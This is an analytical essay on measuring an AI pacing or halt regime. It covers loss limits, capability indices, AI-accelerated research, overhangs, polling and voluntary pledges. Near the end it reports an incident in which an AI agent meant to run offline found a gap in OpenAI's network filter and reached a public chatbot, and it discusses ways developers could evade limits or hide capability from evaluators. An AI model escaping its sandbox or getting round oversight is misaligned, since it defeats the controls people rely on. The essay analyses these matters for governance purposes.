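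The choice of text is harder to settle. OpenAI's sample is code, and a company that trained heavily on code would do better on it than one that trained on novels. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared set. The third party would have to keep the text secret and replace it regularly, because a model that had trained on the passages would score misleadingly well. After each replacement, new scores would not be comparable with earlier ones unless evaluators retested some old models on the new text.

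Larsen and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, support a simple loss limit, under which companies would train no model with a loss below a set level for at least the next few months. They prefer other ways of pacing AI, such as limits on research compute. They find it plausible that later training could turn one of today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. They also point out that someone could easily evade it. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite loss on any text containing one, but could still be extremely capable.

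Auditors would catch crude attempts to evade a loss limit. But if a company switched to predicting several tokens at once, for example, they may be unable to tell whether it did so to evade the limit or to improve the model. Larsen and colleagues accept this uncertainty because they want companies to establish some standard now and amend it later. That is a good argument for adopting a loss limit as a first step in pacing, but a much weaker one for including it in a treaty that governments might take years to amend.

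### Capability indices and time horizons

A composite index measures finished models, so it includes the gains from later training that loss misses. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a method from educational testing in which every model has an ability and every test has a difficulty, both on one scale. In the method's usual form, with *s* for how sharply a test separates weak models from strong ones,

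expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s* × (ability − difficulty)))

On a test with a difficulty of 150 and *s* of 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 should get half the questions right, and one with 160 should get 73%. Models at 190 and 200 would score 98% and 99%, so the test would barely separate them. The index lets evaluators add harder tests as models improve and estimate a model's ability from whichever tests it has taken, even if no model has taken them all. This would matter a great deal under a ten-year regime, because few of today's tests would still be useful by the end.

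The method depends on having enough models that have been run on both the old and the new tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from public data, and hundreds of tests, most of them its own. Few results link the two groups, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic also tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones, which favours Claude. A treaty body would need to run every model itself under the same conditions.

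Whether AI progress appears to accelerate can depend on the choice of tests. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024, when companies began to use much more reinforcement learning, as in the two years before. It found no acceleration in one of the four capability measures it examined. That measure allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies had not been training their models under those conditions. Developers who knew which tests a regime used could hold down the measured pace by neglecting the skills they tested and improving others.

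METR's time horizon is easier to explain to a legislator. It is the length of software task that an AI completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed it to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the differences in speed between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A law that banned models with a measured horizon above 40 hours might in effect set the limit anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time is therefore good for judging a pacing regime, but the horizon itself is a poor basis for a legal ceiling.

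Even the pace needs careful interpretation, because equal multiples of task length are not equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between two minutes and half an hour, then rises steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A regime that took effect as models passed the half-hour mark could have seemed to slow progress when the tasks had only become harder.

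METR's own evaluators, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". Different measures can also diverge. OpenAI's loss shows a break in early 2026 that appears in neither ECI nor METR's own composite index. In a note of 5 December, three of METR's researchers suggest that a model's score depends on its base model and on how well it uses long outputs. On that account, longer and better reasoning raised OpenAI's scores in 2024 and 2025 while its base models barely improved, and better base models have since accounted for more of the progress. METR presents this as a hypothesis and, according to Techkoll, reviews such notes less thoroughly than its main research.

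If the hypothesis is right, an evaluator who tracked only OpenAI's loss would have reported almost no progress until 2026 and then a sudden surge, while one who tracked an index would have reported a fairly steady climb. The index is the better guide to what models can do, so I am inclined to give it more weight when judging the regime and to treat loss as an early warning.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

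A regime concerned with runaway progress also needs to know why the pace is changing. If AI systems do more of the research that improves AI, each advance can speed up the next. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most serious attempt so far to measure this effect from inside a company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment.

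METR found that Anthropic's scores on its version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it.

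It also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On that guess, a pace that rose from 1 to 2 would have reached only about 1.2 without AI's help. The estimate is highly uncertain, and there are rival explanations. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun that year, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when its reasoning models appeared, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have been getting the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later, with little contribution from AIs doing research. Tadepalli's explanation, growth in research compute, would also reduce the share due to AI.

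A one-off gain from reinforcement learning would leave the pace at its new level, while a feedback loop could keep raising it. Davidson thinks METR's findings make a feedback loop somewhat more likely, because the pace of progress doubled even though training compute grew no faster than before. He still finds it plausible that a shortage of compute would limit the acceleration later.

Outsiders can do little to settle the dispute because Anthropic redacted parts of the published assessment. It removed its analysis of several possible bottlenecks and the details of the other factors that probably contributed in late 2025. Both are directly relevant to how much of the acceleration came from AI and whether it will continue. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and say whether they depended on redacted evidence. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other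 developers go faster. That is a legitimate aim under a regime meant to slow AI down, and a treaty body would face the same conflict between protecting such information and letting outsiders check its findings whenever it published a report.

A company's public summary can also differ from what it tells an evaluator. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

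The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged in early November that the company had already crossed it. Days later Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The index's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 included two, so no evaluator could have settled the question from the index alone. A rule that takes effect at a factor of two should therefore specify who must prove what when the estimate is close, because otherwise the company will choose the interpretation that suits it.

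The acceleration also makes it harder to choose a baseline. Suppose a limit takes effect in January 2027 and Anthropic's scores then rise as fast as they did before October 2025. If the best possible result is no progress at all, the Oslo-Potsdam score is 0.47 when the evaluator assumes that progress without the limit would have continued at 1.9 times that pace, and 0.29 at 1.4 times. With the older pace as the baseline, the score is zero.

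### What a flat curve can hide

Lifland's concern that unused algorithms would accumulate under a limit on training also applies to chips and finished models. Analysts call this accumulated stock an overhang. An evaluator who saw only public models would record years of success, then a jump in capability when the limit ended or someone broke it.

OpenAI may be an example, though it was under no limit. Apart from GPT-4.5, its models' loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, and then it fell steeply. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements, and that once it solved the problem, it could apply those improvements and a large stock of new chips within months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, similarly described a model from around March 2026 as two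 years of research coming together. gw presents this as the explanation to beat and doesn't claim to have proved it. Internal records of when OpenAI discovered and first used each method would settle much of the question.

How much progress accumulates under a limit depends on what the regime restricts. Suppose a limit lasts three years, and each year algorithms improve threefold and the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold, as it did in Epoch AI's latest figures. Over the three years, algorithms would improve 27-fold and the stock of chips would grow about 18-fold.

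Under a cap on FLOP, developers use better algorithms immediately in the runs they are allowed. Effective compute rises 27-fold during the three years, and the new chips allow a further 18-fold jump when the cap ends. Under a cap on loss or test scores, capability stays level, but the jump when the cap ends could be about 475-fold. The total increase is the same in both cases, so a flat capability curve may only mean that all of the gains are postponed until the cap ends. If the regime also slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year and stopped the chip stock from growing, the total increase would be 3.4-fold.

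Larsen and colleagues reply that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. They argue that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained, and that a regime that lifted its limits gradually might never release the overhang all at once. This is persuasive as long as the regime controls the release. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, argues that if China stole the stored algorithms, the pacing would probably end suddenly. The stock of unused methods is therefore a risk in itself, and an evaluator should report its size every year along with the level of capability.

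| What accumulates | Limit that tends to cause it | Measurement that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Cap on loss or capability | Loss that each developer reaches in a small standard training run with its best methods |
| Chips | Cap on training runs or research compute | Chips that are idle, or that a company could quickly move back to research |
| Unreleased models | Delay before release or use | Register of every internal model, with its loss, test scores and dates |

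The standard training run could use 10^22 FLOP, too little to produce a dangerous model. If a developer reached the same loss with a third of the compute it had needed a year earlier, its training methods would have become three times as efficient, regardless of which models it had released. A developer could leave its best methods out of the run, so auditors would also have to read its research code. Some methods may work only at larger scales, and a run this small would not detect them.

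Records of research activity would help to check the result. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a deliberately broad definition of work that improves capability, because they think it is better to include harmless work than to miss harmful work. But they treat activities that use little compute as negligible. This is risky for anyone trying to detect unused algorithms, because many of the innovations that Barnett studied needed very little compute.

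Unreleased models are the easiest part of an overhang to measure once evaluators are inside the company. Anthropic's disclosures give a first estimate of how far public models trail private ones. On the company's index, an internal model from September 2026 scored 181.8 and the strongest internal model in November scored 186.3, while Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, scored 179.4. Anthropic's public models had gained about 2.5 points a month between Fable 5 in June and Opus 5.5 in September. At that rate, the 6.9-point gap between the November model and Fable 5.2 equals almost three months of progress.

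The gap between public and internal models also affects how fast progress appears. In November, the loss of Anthropic's best public model was 0.013 lower than that of Mythos Preview, from April, while the loss of its best internal model was 0.025 lower, almost twice the difference. Anthropic may also have had a better private model in April, so the second figure could exaggerate the pace. A complete register would remove this uncertainty.

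Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admit embedded evaluators, who would have employee-like access and could test models before release. Anthropic also proposes to publish what share of its AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee the agents doing it. A sharp rise in that share without any improvement in its public models would suggest that the company was using a stronger model internally than it sold. 机器之心 reports that Amodei has suggested a related measure, a cooling-off period of some days before a company uses a newly trained model for capabilities research, so that evaluators could examine it first.

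On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Since April the loss of Anthropic's models, including internal ones, had been falling by about 0.043 a year, so six weeks of progress corresponds to a drop of roughly 0.005. That is the difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released about a month apart. An evaluator could not detect a delay this small from the capability curve and would have to ask when the training run began.

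## Public support over several years

Public support does not directly stop developers from training AI models, but it is thought to make rules easier to pass, fund and keep when governments change. Scher and colleagues expect that a halt could last decades, and a regime that began in 2027 and ran for twenty years would have to last through five American presidential elections. The evidence comes from the campaign for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s and from polls, most of them American and all taken without a full regime in place.

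### What people tell pollsters

The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans answered "too fast". The question didn't mention any policy, so people who answered "too fast" might want anything from better labelling to a ban.

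Polls about stopping AI also find majority support, but most come from organisations with a stake in the answer. In September 2026 Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported temporarily pausing advanced AI development and permanently banning superintelligence, and 25% opposed. Support was 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans. Because the question combined the two measures, support for either one alone is unknown from this poll. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Anyone evaluating a treaty would want a separate question about support for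 such agreements.

Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, polled 1,000 registered voters in late September and found that 58% opposed companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). A survey published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. These results are compatible if people see a pause as a way of slowing down, but they suggest that a halt with no end date would have less support.

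A treaty would also need support elsewhere. In Britain, 60% of respondents to a January 2025 poll for the campaign group ControlAI favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China saw AI products as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39% in the United States. Neither poll included a question about joining a treaty. Voters in China can't replace the government, so budgets and official decisions would be better evidence of the country's commitment than polls.

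### Importance, costs and votes

People can agree with a policy without caring much about it. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But they rated each priority separately, so they didn't have to choose between them. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* surveys, people name the country's main problem in their own words. In every monthly survey from March to September 2026, 1% or fewer named the advancement of computers or technology. Some people worried about AI may have answered "unemployment" instead, but no more than 3% gave that answer in any month.

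Congressional staff seem aware that AI is a low priority for most voters. In April, 6% of senior staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) named AI and data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters in the midterm elections, while 93% named inflation. The ranking held up in the autumn, when voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). On election day, about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the top issue and 3 in 10 the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

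Willingness to make sacrifices is harder to measure because most polls mention only a mild one. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a Harris poll in which 77% wanted companies to build AI slowly and get it right, even if that delayed breakthroughs. Few respondents could say how a delayed breakthrough would affect them personally. Researchers could measure willingness better by quoting randomly assigned groups different prices for the same policy. If support for a halt were 65% at no cost, 55% at $100 per household a year and 40% at $500, it would lose its majority somewhere between $100 and $500. Researchers could also tell some groups about non-financial drawbacks, such as slower medical research or a smaller American lead over China.

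Votes are stronger evidence, but so far they concern data centres. On 2 June 2026 voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on them, which the Miami Herald says is believed to be the first to pass by ballot initiative. People oppose data centres largely because of their energy and water use and their noise, so someone who voted for the ban might not object to a company training AI models elsewhere. National politicians also seem to distinguish between opposing data centres and opposing AI. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) found candidates from both parties backing moratoria on data centres, while likely Democratic presidential candidates avoided endorsing a pause on AI itself.

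### How wording moves the result

Two Fox News polls of American voters, published within about two months of each other, show how much results depend on the question asked. In December 2025, 8 in 10 voters chose a careful approach to developing AI, to manage potential risks, over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Fox News Poll*). The later poll asked about the pace at which people were using AI, and 6 in 10 said "too quickly" while 1 in 3 said "about the right pace" (Bevan 2026, *To AI or Not To AI?*).

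A campaigner could therefore cite either 80% or 60% as the share of Americans who favor caution. The most likely reason for the gap is that the December question had no middle option, so people content with the current pace had to pick a side, and "careful" is an appealing word. The later question was also about use rather than development, which may explain some of the difference.

Mentioning a downside usually lowers support. In a September 2025 poll of 1,700 registered voters for the advocacy group Demand Progress, 79% wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, but only 57% wanted more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress" (*Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules*, Demand Progress, 2025). The two proposals differ, so the downside may explain only part of the 22-point drop. Respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they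 are shown. In a March 2026 Ipsos poll cited by Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% agreed that people need to keep up with it, though people can sincerely hold both views.

Polls can differ widely even on a concrete question. Gallup found 70% of Americans opposed to data centres in their communities, while the Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49% opposed to new ones in their area. An evaluator who took the first figure from one year and the second from the next would report a 21-point drop in opposition, when opinion might not have changed.

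### Tracking a trend

A trend is reliable only if the same pollster asks the same question, with the same answer options, of the same population each time. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* gives a figure for February 2026, and Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports one from an Economist/YouGov poll in May. Because these figures come from different pollsters, they don't form a reliable trend.

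| Poll | Reported or conducted | Too fast |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, in Bevan | By early February 2026 | 60% |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 63% |
| Economist/YouGov, in Tech Newsday | May 2026 | 71% |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | September 2026 | 64% |

Four pollsters asked four different questions, so the apparent peak in alarm in May and the decline afterward may not reflect a real change in opinion. The close match between Pew and AP-NORC is also misleading, because 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", while almost all of AP-NORC's chose one of the three answers about pace. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% said "too quickly" to Pew and 65% said "too fast" to AP-NORC.

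Chance also moves the results of identical questions. Suppose a poll of 1,000 people finds that 64% think AI is developing too fast, and a year later the same question put to another 1,000 finds 60%. The 95% margin of error on the change is

1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 1,000 + 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.043

or 4.3 percentage points. The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of 8.3 points to a rise of 0.3, and the evaluator can't rule out that opinion stayed the same.

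Real polls are less precise than this formula implies, because pollsters give some answers more weight so that the sample matches the population. AP-NORC reported a margin of error of 2.9 points for its 2,140 interviews, while the simple formula gives 2.1. If weighting had the same effect on the two polls of 1,000, the margin on the change would be about 5.8 points. Each poll would need about 4,300 people for an 80% chance of detecting a real four-point fall.

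Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell by this much in a year, from 31% to 27%, which Gallup (2026) sensibly called a slight change. Larger shifts are easier to believe. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points in about a year, to 55%. However, YouGov (2026) found no significant change when it repeated its questions about AI and jobs after five months.

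If support fell by 2 points a year, the change would be too small to detect between two consecutive polls of 1,000 people, but a line fitted through five annual polls would show it clearly. A treaty body should therefore settle its survey questions before the regime begins and pay for the same survey every year.

It should also publish the results by party. If support rose to 90% among Democrats and fell to 38% among Republicans, the national figure might hardly move, but the regime would be in danger at the next change of government. Support within the less enthusiastic party is a better guide to whether the regime will last than the national average. In 2026 the American public did not clearly favor either party on AI. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to handle it well, and in July 51% told the Pew Research Center that they agreed with neither party's policies on it. That could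 change quickly once one party passes a law and the other campaigns against it.

### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze tested whether a large majority can change policy on a dangerous technology. It called on the United States and the Soviet Union to both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In polls, around 70% of Americans agreed. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and that November voters approved freeze measures in eight of the nine states that had one on the ballot. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149.

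The nuclear freeze campaign can be read as a failure. The Senate rejected the freeze, and new American missiles arrived in Europe in late 1983. A year later President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Many voters evidently supported the freeze but cared more about other issues. Support also fell sharply when pollsters suggested that the Soviet Union might cheat or gain an advantage. Support for an AI treaty could fall in a similar way if pollsters suggested that China might cheat.

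On the other reading, the campaign influenced policy without winning its main demand. Reagan opened talks on reducing long-range nuclear weapons in June 1982, the month of the New York march, and began saying publicly that nobody could win a nuclear war. Congress later cut the planned deployment of the new MX missile from 100 to 50. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of missiles.

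The timing makes it plausible that the campaign had some influence on the 1982 talks. It is harder to credit the campaign with the 1987 treaty, because Reagan personally disliked nuclear weapons and Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power by then. Despite 70% support, there was no freeze within the five years when the campaign was strongest. The Data for Progress poll found about the same level of support for pausing AI, but there is no comparable record of statewide votes.

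### When success erodes support

A prevention regime could lose public support because it works. Fewer AI agents will break out of their test environments and make the news, but people will still notice the regime's drawbacks, such as higher computing prices or a delayed medical tool. Vaccination programmes face the same problem, because once a disease is rare, parents hear more about side effects than about the disease.

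Support can also rise after a regime fails, so rising support is not evidence that a regime is working. If a hidden project caused a disaster and support for the regime then jumped to 90%, the indicator would be at its highest just after the failure.

An evaluator can partly resolve this by asking separately how worried people are about AI and whether the limits should stay. If worry falls from 60% to 40% while support for the limits stays at 65%, people may have come to trust the regime. If both fall, the next legislature may well weaken the regime.

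Some people may also support a halt to protect their jobs, which it can't guarantee. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. The MIRI draft would let companies keep using existing models, which could go on replacing workers. Someone who backed the treaty to protect their job might turn against it within a few years, even if it had stopped every banned training run.

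### Firmer signs of support

Support is harder to exaggerate in a government's record of what it is willing to spend and defend than in a poll. The simplest example is the regime's budget, which an evaluator should adjust for inflation and compare with the amount of work. A fixed budget of $100 million would lose about a quarter of its value over ten years at 3% inflation. If the number of registered chips doubled in that time, the real budget per chip would fall by more than 60%.

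A law's survival through a change of government is stronger evidence, provided that the incoming party had opposed the law. It would mean little if nobody had enforced the law. A government can also keep a law but cut the inspectors' posts, so an evaluator should check both the law and the budget.

Cross-party support can be measured before any election tests the regime, by the share of the less supportive party that votes in favour. A bill that passes with 95% of one party and 5% of the other is more exposed to the next election than one that passes with 70% of each. An American treaty would need broad support from the start, since ratification takes two-thirds of the senators present. The Sanders and Casar bill is far from that. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called its support in Congress unclear, although 63% of Republican voters in the Data for Progress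 poll backed it. Republican senators voting for AI limits that cost companies in their own states money would be stronger evidence of durability than another few points in a national poll.

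## Why summit communiqués and voluntary pledges are weak evidence

Governments can express support for limits on AI without passing a law, by signing a joint statement at a summit. Companies can express support by signing a pledge. These texts are tempting indicators because they make headlines and are easy to count. The evidence about them comes from current voluntary measures and from older research on treaties and on the promises of the G7 and G20, two groups of large economies.

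### What the AI summits produced

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to study the risks together and to develop "risk-based policies", which could differ by country. The only future date in the text is 2024, when they expected to meet again.

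A smaller group at Bletchley discussed a more concrete measure, cooperation on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and a number of AI companies as backers, but not China. Four developers agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). OpenAI and Anthropic signed formal testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute that August.

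The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a leaders' declaration from ten countries and the European Union. China didn't sign it, though the UK government (2024) noted that a Chinese delegation took part in person. More importantly, 16 companies made a set of promises, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, with thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

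The pledge that 16 companies signed in Seoul is close to a promise of prevention, but each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. Four more companies signed later, making 20. At the end of 2025, METR counted 12 companies with a published framework, 10 of them from the original 16. xAI met the deadline with a draft, which it said it would finish within three months but took six to complete. Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai, signed in Seoul but was not among METR's 12. It has since published the weights of its GLM models and can't withdraw them if a risk turns out to be intolerable.

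At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain declined. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address national security. A year later, the United States joined more than 80 countries in signing the New Delhi Declaration, according to MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026). MeriTalk quotes the declaration's support for "industry-led voluntary measures" and contrasts this with the Bletchley summit's focus on safety.

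The number of signatories roughly tripled from 2023 to 2026 while the commitment to safety weakened, so an evaluator who counted signatures would have mistakenly recorded steady progress.

### A likelihood ratio close to one

A text is evidence of effective governance only if governments are likelier to issue it when governance is effective than when it isn't. "Effective" here means that governments will actually restrain frontier development. Statisticians express the comparison as a likelihood ratio:

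likelihood ratio = chance of the text if governance is effective ÷ chance of the text if it is not

The evaluator starts with some odds that governance is effective and multiplies them by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Summits are almost as likely to produce a communiqué when governments don't intend to act as when they do. Governments give up very little by signing, and the host country wants a text to announce either way. Diplomats can also soften the wording until governments with opposite aims accept it. In New Delhi, the American delegation signed the declaration while also promoting "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

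Suppose a summit ends with a communiqué 95% of the time if governance is effective and 90% of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so a communiqué should raise an evaluator's confidence that governance is effective from 20% to 21%. Four communiqués in a row would raise it to 24% if each were independent evidence, but they aren't, because officials usually start from the last summit's text and invite most of the same countries.

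On the same assumptions, a summit that ended without a communiqué would be more informative. The ratio would be 0.05 ÷ 0.10, or 0.5, and confidence would fall from 20% to 11%. A single government's refusal to sign isn't necessarily a bad sign. When Britain refused in Paris, it was running one of the strongest government testing programmes in the world, and part of its complaint was that the text was too weak on security.

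A count of communiqués also ignores whether each one supports or hinders prevention. In September 2026 all 20 G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding framework that encourages governments to avoid creating new AI regulators. G20 leaders are due to adopt it formally in Florida in December. The framework would add one to the count, even though a government that followed it would find it harder to run a licensing scheme.

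### Four tests for a pledge

Four questions help to separate a pledge that could constrain someone from one that couldn't:

- Does it contain an obligation specific enough that an outsider could tell whether the signatory had broken it?
- Is there a deadline?
- Does someone independent of the signatory check the result?
- Does a failure have a consequence?

Each of these gives an insincere signatory more to lose by making the pledge, which raises the likelihood ratio. The table applies them to the Bletchley Declaration, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the pause in training that OpenAI reported in September 2026.

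| Test | Bletchley Declaration | White House accord | OpenAI's pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific obligation | No | Partly: to hire an auditor, but with standards the companies set | Yes: OpenAI named the work it would stop |
| Deadline | No, apart from another meeting | Yes, for setting up the checks but not for finishing an audit | No date, only conditions for resuming |
| Independent verifier | No | Partly: an outside auditor whom the company hires | Partly: outsiders tested the systems, but OpenAI decided when to resume |
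| Consequence | No | None stated | None |

#### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should have controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team to confirm that the controls work. An outside auditor should assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and see that problems are fixed.

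The original two pages had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on board oversight is softer. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by that date.

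These dates are an improvement, because on 1 January anyone can ask each company for its auditor's name. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive the report two years later and still have met every date.

Verification under the accord is weaker than the word "auditor" suggests. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and needn't publish the findings. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. Companies also choose and pay their own financial auditors, and those audits still have some value. But financial auditors publish an opinion, can lose their licence and work to standards that the client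 didn't write, whereas an AI auditor under the accord would judge a company largely against its own internal standards.

The signatories have good reason to expect criticism if they fail. Trump called the accord morally binding, and House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of consequences without specifying them. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force as warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the accord creates no regulatory requirement, so any penalty would have to come from existing law or bad publicity.

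Even perfect compliance would reveal little about prevention, because all six companies could meet every deadline and train models ten times larger in February.

The public can't check whether anyone is keeping to a separate federal arrangement, because nobody outside it can read the terms. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models, and in September the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had to ask the president to release the framework for them. There may be good security reasons for keeping parts of that framework private.

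#### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's 2026 pause is stronger evidence than a promise because it was an action. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent that was supposed to be working offline found a gap in OpenAI's network filter and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the agent's training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more security testing.

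Work resumed on 1 October. By then, OpenAI had tightened its controls and cut frontier training off from the internet, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练* reports that METR and the research group Redwood Research said that week they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Their involvement shows that outsiders had some access, but it doesn't establish that the work had stopped. The public evidence for the pause is OpenAI's own account. Job logs or electricity records could confirm it, and an auditor could also check whether the company had moved the idle chips to other research.

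A pause of at most 11 days is too short to show up in any capability trend. Governance may not explain it either, since a company whose experimental software has just escaped onto the internet might well stop to fix the hole for its own protection. Axios' August report *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had described OpenAI and Anthropic as slowing some releases, and OpenAI as also pausing some work, and added, "But neither is stopping."

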